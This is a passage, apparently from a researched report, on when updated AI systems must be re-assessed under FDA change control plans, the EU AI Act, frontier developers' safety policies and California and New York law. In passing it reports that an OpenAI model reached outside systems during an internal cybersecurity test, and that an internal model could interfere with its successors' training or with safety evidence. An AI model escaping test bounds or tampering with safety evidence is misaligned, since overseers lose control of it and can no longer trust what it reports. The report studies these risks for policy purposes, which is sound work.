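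A strict criterion also blocks some good updates. A model with a true sensitivity of 93% would fail this test by chance about a quarter of the time, while one with a true sensitivity of only 90% would pass about 4% of the time. With more test cases, fewer good updates would fail.

The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model could reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every X-ray. The FDA expects the company to compare each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, which helps the company notice small losses in performance that add up over several updates.

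When the version that detected 460 fails, the company must record the failure and keep that version off the market. It may repeat the test only if an investigation finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a computer fault that corrupted some of the images. Without that restriction, a company could keep testing until it got a lucky result. Repeated testing also gradually teaches developers which cases are in the test set. The FDA asks companies that plan to reuse test data how they will prevent this.

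If the company decides that a lower bound of 89% is good enough, it has to change the plan. The FDA generally has to authorize the new plan through another application, though it focuses its review on what has changed. IMDRF notes that some regulators may accept minor amendments without re-authorization. When the company next applies to the FDA for any reason, it summarizes the updates made so far, and the agency doesn't intend to review their adequacy again.

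The statute also keeps updates that the FDA hasn't reviewed from becoming the standard for other products. Many manufacturers bring a device to the American market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already sold. If the older device has a change control plan, a competitor must compare its product with the version the FDA originally authorized, or with a later version that the FDA has cleared in a new application.

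### IMDRF's principles and the difficulties it admits

N90 is meant to give regulators a common understanding of plans. It has no legal force, and it doesn't define which changes are acceptable. It sets out five principles:

- A plan should be focused and bounded, covering specific changes within the original intended use.
- It should be risk-based, with the company's risk management shaping its design and use.
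- It should be evidence-based, so the company keeps gathering evidence that the device is safe and that its benefits outweigh its risks.
- It should be transparent, so users know how the device performs before and after a change.
- It should take a "total product lifecycle" perspective, with the company using feedback and new data for as long as the device exists.

The first principle matters most here because the other four would be good advice for almost any medical device. N90 also calls for acceptance criteria that are "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful", but it doesn't specify the numbers, so companies and regulators have to set them.

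The lack of numbers is a particular problem when a company uses one AI model to grade another. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance on change control plans calls for justified reference standards and sequestered test data, but it sets no validation thresholds for a language model used as a judge. If the judge misses a type of error, it may favor an update that makes that error. The paper proposes that companies document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that such a judge selects. The evidence it cites is recent, and 19 of its 66 references are preprints.

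IMDRF acknowledges that these plans have drawbacks. A company needs more time and money to prepare an application with a plan, which could delay the first sale of the device. Regulators have more to review, and some must meet the same legal deadline with or without a plan. If the company changes the plan, it may have to apply again. It also has to track how successive changes combine. Countries differ on which changes need approval, so a plan written for one market may not work in another, and some countries don't accept plans.

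IMDRF suggests that a company worried about delay leave the plan out of its first application and submit it with the first change to the device. By then the company will have seen the device in use and may have a better idea of which changes it needs. But the first update still has to wait for an ordinary review. Alternatively, if the FDA can't resolve its objections to a plan, it may authorize the device once the company withdraws the plan.

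### How many devices have plans

Few companies have used the option so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA databases and found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices the agency authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. They considered this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. Because companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, they concluded that unidentified barriers other than inexperience remained. The burdens that IMDRF lists may be one reason for the low use, and timing may be another, since the final guidance appeared only in December 2024, two years into the period.

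The count is probably a little low. The first plan in the data dated from the third quarter of 2023 (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*), but the FDA authorized a device with a plan in February of that year, so the researchers seem to have missed at least one.

Eglovitch also reports that a list of changes was public for 90% of the plans, a protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were public for 72%. Among the plans with a notification scheme, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions, and only 30% on contacting users directly. These figures show only whether each element was reported, which is a low standard. A public summary can mention a protocol without giving the performance requirements, although the FDA recommends that companies publish those too.

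### Two real plans

The device from February 2023 was Caption Health software that estimates ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. In the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), the FDA created a formal device category for software of this type that comes with a change control plan. Companies that make similar products can now use a less burdensome application process if they meet the category's requirements.

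Those requirements make some of the guidance's advice binding. A company must document its planned changes and how it will test them, and assess their risks. The label must disclose that the device has a plan, describe the changes made so far and the device's current performance, include a version history, and explain how users will hear about updates. The FDA listed misunderstanding of updates as a separate risk. For example, a doctor who doesn't know that an update has changed which images the software accepts may use it wrongly. The order doesn't include the pass marks in Caption Health's plan.

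More is known about the plan for Fibresolve, because its maker, the Californian company IMVARIA, took part in a published study of an update. Fibresolve examines CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, and helps specialists diagnose it before they resort to a biopsy. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company moved from version 1, which used only the scan, to version 2, which adds a second network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If this information is missing, the software uses version 1.

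Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the same targets as version 1. In addition, neither its sensitivity nor its specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly leaves unflagged) could be more than 10 percentage points below version 1's. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and wrongly flagged 26 of the other 217, compared with 29. Version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. It therefore passed, but an improvement this small could be due to chance.

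The 10-point margin was generous. Version 1 detected only 41% of the patients with the disease, so a 10-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to detect.

The choice of test data is a bigger concern. The 300 patients were the same ones IMVARIA had used to get version 1 authorized, and the FDA had criticized that evidence. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* notes that the scans dated from 2005 to 2018 and that diagnostic practice had changed since. The agency disagreed with the study's main endpoints, found only a "small probable benefit" and required a further study with modern scans. Testing both versions on the same patients compares them fairly, but it can't show how well version 2 works on today's scans. If a plan lets a company reuse its original test data, the evidence for each update will have the same weaknesses as the evidence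 for the first approval.

Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues write that such improvements could take years to reach patients under the older rules and that the plan shortened the wait considerably, but they don't report how long the update took. They also write that the FDA authorized a change plan with the device, but the agency's public summary doesn't mention one, so doctors who relied on that summary wouldn't know that the software could change without another review.

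### Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Japan has had a similar scheme since 2020, called IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice). A company asks the regulator to confirm a plan for future changes, then notifies the regulator of each change as it happens instead of applying for a new approval. In the United States, companies mostly document such changes in their own files.

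In 2023, the United Kingdom's regulator joined the FDA and Health Canada in issuing guiding principles for predetermined change control plans. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the principles require planned changes to be clearly defined and verifiable. Such principles help a company write one plan for several countries, but they don't give it a legal right to skip a review.

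The EU's device rules rely mainly on the company's quality system and on notified bodies, the independent organizations that assess devices. The EU AI Act exempts changes that the provider defined at the first assessment, but it doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the device rules to let a company agree on a change plan with its notified body.

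### Changes that nobody foresaw

The main objection to change control plans is that they suit only foreseeable changes. In the FDA's example of an intensive care alarm, the company retrains the model to improve its sensitivity and discovers that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the company has to submit a new application before it can market the device for that use.

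That restriction is reasonable because a prediction might lead a nurse to treat a patient who would have been fine, whereas a nurse who hears an alarm goes to a patient who is already unstable. Tests of the alarm provide no evidence about the risk of unnecessary treatment. The company is also no worse off than it would be without a plan, apart from the work of writing one.

A company also has to foresee less than the objection implies. It needs to know what kind of change it will make and which test would expose a bad result, but not what retraining will do to the model. That is practical for scheduled retraining or support for new scanners, which are predictable and recurring.

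The case is harder when the test itself goes out of date. In the ventilator example, the company made exactly the change it had planned, but it had to use a different standard for deciding which answers were right, so the FDA requires a new application. This could easily happen in practice because medical knowledge changes. For example, doctors revised the guidelines for diagnosing pulmonary fibrosis after Fibresolve's original study. A company in that position can either follow its plan and test against an outdated standard, or use the better standard and lose the benefit of the plan until the FDA authorizes a new one.

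Plans are also easier to write for a device with one task, such as the X-ray program, than for a general-purpose model, which may have abilities that nobody thought to include in the plan's tests.

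## Review again only after a substantial change: European Union law

When a company changes a product in a way it hadn't planned in advance, European Union law requires a new assessment only if the change is a "substantial modification". The old assessment still counts if the change is smaller.

The main advantage of a threshold is predictability. A company that knows which updates will need a new assessment can plan for the delay and release the others immediately, and assessors can concentrate on changes that might create new dangers. CERRE warns that if the threshold is too low, companies will avoid improving their systems for fear of triggering new obligations, so it wants routine changes to stay outside the rule. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which gave support or comments for CERRE's series of papers, would benefit from that exclusion, but the concern is reasonable.

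These benefits depend on a company being able to tell whether an update counts as a substantial change. For a high-risk AI system, such as hiring software, the EU AI Act bases this on what the update does. For a general-purpose AI model that another company has modified, the European Commission looks mainly at how much computation the modification took. Computation is easier to measure, but it may be a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed.

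### When a high-risk system needs a new assessment

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an independent assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It is also normally high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, which includes hiring, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and accuracy.

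Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Retraining could affect compliance if it changed the system's accuracy for particular groups of people. A new function that let the system use external tools and act with less supervision could also affect it. *Recital 128*, which explains part of the Act's intent, gives a change of operating system as another example. It covers any change that "may affect" compliance, which is broader than the definition. Under the recital's wording, a new operating system could require a new assessment before anyone had tested its effects, whereas under the definition the provider could test the system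 first and avoid a new assessment if compliance was unaffected. Recitals help courts interpret EU laws but don't override the articles.

The intended purpose can change without any edit to the software. If a company had a tool designed to rank job applicants and used it to choose which employees to dismiss, it would be giving the tool a new purpose.

*Article 43*, on the European Commission's AI Act website, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current user will continue to use the system. For every purpose in Annex III except biometrics, the provider assesses its own system, without a notified body. A provider that substantially modifies its hiring software must therefore repeat its own assessment, but an outside authority may never review the result.

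A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning its changes. Article 43(4) exempts changes to a system that continues to learn after release if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Article 3(23) more broadly excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned, so the exclusion should also cover scheduled retraining of a locked model.

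This resembles an American change control plan, except that the provider of hiring software approves its own plan instead of submitting it to a regulator. CERRE describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. A broad assessment takes more work at the start, but fewer later changes then require a new one. Unless an authority checked, a provider that wrote a broad plan and did little testing would still need fewer new assessments.

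Under *Article 25*, also on the European Commission's website, a customer, importer or other company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The same applies to a company that gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. The original provider is no longer responsible for the modified system but must help the new provider. Amendments in July 2026 specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to help if it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

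### The same idea in product and cybersecurity law

The threshold comes from older rules on physical products. The Commission's *Blue Guide* to those rules, as CERRE summarizes it, treats a modified product as new if it meets three conditions:

- The change altered the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the first risk assessment did not foresee.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has risen.
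- Someone supplies the modified product or puts it into service.

Under the EU's *Blue Guide*, software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The guide isn't binding, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation will make a similar definition of "substantial modification" law from January 2027.

Under the *Blue Guide*, a change that only makes a product safer isn't substantial, because it neither creates a new hazard nor raises the risk. The AI Act's definition doesn't require a new hazard or a higher risk. Read literally, it could cover an unplanned update that reduced a hiring system's bias, since that update would also affect compliance. Recital 128 links the Act's concept to the established one in product law, which is a good argument for the narrower reading, but the text leaves the question open.

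The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, has a nearly identical test. A change is substantial if it affects compliance with the essential security requirements or modifies the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. The Commission announced guidance on the law in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. According to CERRE, under a draft of that guidance the decision depended on whether a software update introduced or increased risks that the original assessment had not anticipated. The factors included whether the update created new ways to attack the product or made a known risk more likely or more serious. By that test, a patch that closes a security hole would usually not be substantial, but an update that lets people control the product over the internet might well be.

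CERRE thinks the AI Act could use this method, though not the cybersecurity thresholds. For example, a provider of hiring software would ask whether an update created or increased a risk of discrimination that the first assessment hadn't anticipated. This test is clearer than asking whether the update "affected compliance", and it would exempt changes that only improve the system.

### A recruitment system, change by change

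CERRE illustrates the AI Act's test with a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs, a purpose for which the vendor has assessed it. The retailer then starts using the software to evaluate current employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor's assessment didn't anticipate these changes, because the purpose has changed and the new data and video feature may alter the system's accuracy and risks. The retailer would become the provider and would have to assess software that it didn't develop.

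CERRE also describes four smaller changes, which are harder to classify.

In one case, the retailer leaves the software unchanged but uses it for every job it advertises. All of this is hiring, which Annex III lists as a single use, and CERRE finds the law ambiguous when a purpose expands within one listed use. The wording of Article 3(23) favors a new assessment because it refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, and the vendor assessed this one only for entry-level retail jobs. A new assessment also makes practical sense because tests on applicants for shop jobs provide little evidence about how well the software ranks accountants.

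Routine retraining is a harder case. The personnel department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its results for different demographic groups. If the vendor planned for this and set limits on the shift, the retailer needs no new assessment while the results stay within them. Without a plan, whether it needs one depends on the size of the shift. Suppose the original version shortlisted 30% of qualified men and 29% of qualified women. If the retrained version shortlisted 31% of the men and 22% of the women, it would be difficult to argue that compliance was unaffected. If the figures were 30% and 27%, reasonable people could disagree about whether compliance was affected.

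The retailer can't know which of these results it has until it tests the retrained model. So if the threshold depends on a change's effects, a company still has to test routine updates and can avoid only the formal assessment afterward.

The personnel department might instead use the vendor's settings screen to change how much weight the software gives to each part of an application and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The vendor clearly expected customers to change these settings, but it may not have tested the results. If its assessment covered every setting the screen allows, the retailer can reasonably treat the new settings as planned, much as aircraft engineers can vary a parameter within a verified range. If the vendor tested only the default settings, the retailer could become the provider of a high-risk system without realizing it. Vendors could prevent this by limiting the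 screen to settings they have tested.

Finally, the vendor might replace the general-purpose model underneath its software with a newer version that significantly changes the accuracy of the rankings. That is probably a substantial modification unless the first assessment anticipated it, for example by specifying tests that any replacement had to pass. The exemption for systems that continue to learn fits poorly because the change comes from installing a different model, not from learning. The vendor remains the provider, so it is responsible for the new assessment.

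Even a trial of the new model could create a legal problem. Developers often test an update by giving it to a random share of users and comparing the results. CERRE notes that regulators could regard this as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system, which might need a new assessment first. The Act allows testing of high-risk systems in real conditions, but only with a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

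CERRE suggests that the Commission make these decisions easier by publishing examples of changes that do and don't count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical device software already does. Examples would help more with the settings screen and the extra job roles than with retraining, because the same retraining procedure can be harmless one year and harmful the next. The definition also covers only one system at a time, so it could leave out an update's effect on another product, such as the ward alarm that depended on a recalibrated surgical score.

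### General-purpose systems have no assessed purpose

The test for a substantial change compares the changed system with the one the provider assessed. A general-purpose chatbot usually has no assessed version to compare against, because nobody has carried out a conformity assessment for a particular high-risk use. If a company uses the chatbot to build a tool that filters job applicants, Article 25 makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

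CERRE finds it less clear whether a company becomes a provider when it gives all its employees a general assistant and some HR staff use it to summarize applications or compare candidates, but still rank the candidates themselves. Treating the company as a provider would give many employers duties that lawmakers designed for developers. Otherwise, employees could gradually come to rely on the assistant in hiring without anyone assessing it for that purpose.

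An assistant that plans its own work and uses other software makes this harder. It might start comparing job candidates as one step in a larger task, even though nobody chose to use it for hiring. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to such a case because it is based on the assumption that somebody decided to change the purpose.

### One-third of the original computation

The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. They must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models and others with comparable impact, must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

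Thousands of companies fine-tune these models for their own products. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on when such a company, a "downstream modifier", becomes a provider itself. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

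Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the one-third threshold at about 1.7 × 10²⁵. A bank that fine-tunes the model with 10²⁴ operations has used only 2% of the original computation. It would need to use almost 17 times as many operations to reach the threshold.

Developers often keep their training figures secret, so the bank may not know the threshold. Freshfields, a law firm, explains that a modifier that can't know or estimate the original model's training compute should use a third of 10²⁵ operations if the model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. For this model, the fallback would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The bank is still below that, but a company that used 5 × 10²⁴ would be above the fallback and well below the true threshold, so it would have a good reason to ask the developer for the real figure.

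Under this rule, a company could use 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to modify this model without reaching the threshold, even though the Act would presume systemic risk in a model trained from scratch with that much computation. The larger the original model, the more a modifier can train it without becoming a provider.

The one-third figure is only an indicator, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that computation isn't the only possible reason to treat a change as significant. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards might greatly increase its systemic risk with very little computation. But the European Commission says in its published answers about the guidelines that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, "specifically when" they use more than a third. Most companies will probably rely on that answer. Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't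 specify whether a modifier must count several smaller modifications together.

A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and any new training data, not the whole model. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

This threshold is predictable and exempts nearly every company that fine-tunes a model, because it doesn't depend on whether the change made the product more dangerous. The test for high-risk systems is meant to determine that.

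### Updates by the original developer

The one-third rule doesn't apply to the company that made the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further development by that company is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model, however much computation it takes. The company therefore can't escape its existing duties by calling an update a new product, and it has to keep its documentation current for as long as the model exists.

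For models with systemic risk, the more important rules are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Before releasing such a model, a developer that has signed the code sends a report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. The report describes the model's risks and explains why they are acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Further training, new tools, a serious incident or a change in how people use the model could each undermine it.

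If the developer's own change makes an update necessary, the developer must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. There are exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed or the developer will release a more capable one within a month.

The code's test suits frontier models better than a computation threshold does, because connecting a model to a new tool may require no training. But the test is less predictable, because the developer has to judge whether a change has undermined its own argument for safety. The developer also has a commercial interest in deciding that it hasn't.

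### Which rules apply now

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

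The rules for general-purpose models are in force, and the AI Office has begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The rules on substantial modification of high-risk systems don't apply yet, so there is no record of how companies or authorities interpret them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national assessment arrangements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. Without the others, providers have no agreed way to measure compliance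 and will find it harder to judge whether an update has affected it.

The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification, which were still in preparation when CERRE published its paper in 2026. The Commission's overview *AI Act*, which covers the July amendments, mentions guidelines on banned practices, transparency and general-purpose models, but none on substantial modification.

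## Re-test when capability or risk has risen: frontier developers' policies and American law

The most serious risk in updating a frontier model is that it gains a dangerous ability the previous version lacked, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers therefore conduct their fullest safety reviews when capability or risk has risen, regardless of the version number. The EU's one-third rule uses computation as a stand-in for such a rise. Developers began with a similar stand-in and have since moved toward judging the rise directly.

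Their reason is that a full evaluation is slow. A developer can run automated tests on every version, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes further evidence that takes much longer to gather, including attempts by human experts to get harmful help from the model and resource-intensive outside evaluations. Testers also need time for elicitation, which means trying different prompts, tools and methods until they are fairly sure they have seen the best the model can do. If they hurry, they will probably underestimate the model.

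Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set a three-month interval between evaluations in its first safety policy, in 2023. Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of changes to the policy that one round in 2024 finished three days late and that the delay made the tests better. Some tests still left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. The company concluded that the short interval had led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, so it doubled the interval to six months. Its explanation for relaxing its own rule deserves some suspicion, but the missing techniques were awkward to admit and support the company's argument.

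Version numbers are also a poor guide to danger because the company chooses them. It may give a slightly retrained model a new number but keep the old number for an existing model that gains access to a powerful tool.

A developer that re-tests a model only when its capability has risen must first know whether it has risen, which is what the tests are meant to find out. One solution is to use a proxy that needs no testing, such as the amount of computation used or the time elapsed. Another is to run tests that need few resources on every model, and more demanding tests only on the models that do well.

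### Effective compute and the 2024 intervals

Effective compute measures how much a model's training has improved, counting both the amount of computation and how efficiently the developer used it. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer uses three times as much computation, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each operation, so effective compute increases ninefold (3 × 3).

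The rule Anthropic adopted in October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment of a model if its effective compute was four times that of the last model assessed, or if six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies needed a time limit because fine-tuning and better tools can add a lot of ability with little computation.

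If effective compute grew ninefold every year, as in Anthropic's example, a fourfold rise would take log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years, or about seven and a half months. A sixfold rise would take almost ten months. At that pace, both companies would reach their time limits for re-testing before their compute thresholds.

Anthropic's first policy also added a safety margin to the fourfold interval. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute away from a dangerous capability. If a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, for example, the tests should start to give warnings at 10. A model that raises no alarm at 9 units is due for another test at 36, so the developer gets the warning well before 60.

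The reasoning is sound if the tests can predict capabilities that far ahead, but Anthropic reported in 2024 that its techniques could not do so with confidence and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. The new policy dropped the fixed sixfold margin, which left the fourfold interval as little more than a rule of thumb.

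### Anthropic's triggers in late 2026

Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold rule too. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed publicly, though the policy doesn't quantify "significantly".

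Anthropic therefore covers a minor update in its next risk report, where it may analyze the update together with similar models if it justifies the grouping. Until then, a system card documents the update by describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic publishes one with each model release, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

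Anthropic compares an updated model with the most capable model already analyzed, not with the model it replaces. If Anthropic improved its cheapest model until it nearly matched its best one, the policy wouldn't require a separate analysis. That is reasonable if the danger comes only from capability, but less so if the cheaper model behaves differently or has weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how grouping works in practice. The section on misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) runs to about sixty pages and centers on two models, Mythos 5 and one called Model 2, with about a page on the others. The report argues, in part, that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. But it also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a good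 record with earlier versions will be least informative right after the change, when the company most needs evidence about the new model.

The trigger for re-testing is weaker when safeguards change. Anthropic commits to keeping the safeguards it has described or reporting noteworthy deviations, generally in its next risk report. It also commits to trying hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. If it loosened a filter the week after publishing a report, the public might not find out for almost six months.

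Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model used only inside the company within 30 days of determining that it poses significantly greater risks than any model Anthropic has publicly analyzed. This covers risks from misalignment and from automated research. Such a model could do harm without reaching a customer, for example by interfering with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, and the model may already have been in use for some time by then.

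Anthropic has also crossed one of its own thresholds, for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress, without pointing to any particular model. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on November 10 the company told investors it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it believed the model had not met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about a rate of progress.

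The rate of progress also matters for the reporting schedule. In Anthropic's example, doubling the pace of a ninefold yearly rise would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold rise (9 × 9). Six months at that pace would bring a ninefold rise, more than twice the rise that used to require a new assessment. The analyses between reports, which depend on the undefined word "significantly", would then matter much more than the reports.

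### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of danger for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could, for example, meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing such a model, even if it does not plan to release it.

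The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any updated system that might plausibly reach a danger level that existing safeguards don't address. A minor update is not normally covered unless its capabilities have risen unexpectedly. A significant change in how customers can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, brings the model back under review if the earlier reports on its capabilities or safeguards no longer apply.

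OpenAI runs quick tests widely to decide which models need closer study. It says that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, and so release them more often. To keep up, it uses "scalable" evaluations, and from time to time it does deeper studies to check that the quick tests still work. It runs a set of these tests on each covered model before release, and a score above a preset level suggests that the model may have reached a new danger level.

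This is a sensible way to ration expert time, but it relies heavily on low scores. OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts or connect better tools. A low score is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model doesn't need the deeper study. The company partly compensates by sometimes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out.

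OpenAI also records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. This record works somewhat like the contracts in a modular safety case. If OpenAI recorded that a model's risks were acceptable because it couldn't run programs unsupervised, an engineer who later gave it that ability would know to reassess those risks.

OpenAI has been revising its rules for unreleased models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that one such model reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. In August, the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and began preparing another version of its framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated a model Critical for the first time, because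 of its hacking ability. A review required only before public release would have come too late for the internal test. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release, with alignment tests and close monitoring for models used internally.

Google DeepMind replaced its fixed intervals with a judgment much like Anthropic's. Under the third version of its framework, from September 2025, it assesses a new frontier model before the first external release, and later versions of the model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The updated framework also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

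The table applies two of these policies to four hypothetical changes, along with the California law described below.

| Change | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's 2025 framework | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning that barely moves test scores | Next risk report, perhaps grouped with similar models | Outside the framework | Report only if the developer considers the change substantial |
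| A tool that lets an existing model run programs by itself | Separate analysis only if Anthropic counts the result as a significantly more capable model | New review if the old reports no longer apply | Unclear |
| A looser filter on biology questions | Usually the next risk report | New review if the old safeguards report no longer applies | Unclear |
| A much stronger model for internal use only | Analysis within 30 days of finding significantly greater risk | Covered if it is an agent that substantially advances capability; safeguards during development if Critical | No public report on the model, but the state receives summaries of internal risk assessments |

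### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California turned part of this practice into law with the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.

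For most developers, the report is short. According to National Law Review, it includes the release date, the kinds of output, the intended uses and a way for users to contact the company. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as the report. The law requires disclosure but not state approval, so the company decides whether to release the model.

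SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, it requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The state can penalize a company for breaking its own framework. But because each company sets its own criteria, two companies could make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to report it.

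The state has limited ways to narrow that difference. An early version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. The California State Assembly analysis of later amendments shows that legislators replaced this power with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. The legislature or a court would probably have to provide a more precise test for modified models.

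SB 53 also covers models used internally, though with less public disclosure. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from such use, and companies give the state confidential summaries of their assessments of these risks, according to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires a report for a new or substantially modified frontier model but sets no numerical test for a substantial modification. A company that complies with California's law will therefore have done much of the work New York requires, but in both states it will have to judge for itself which updates count as substantial modifications.

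### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

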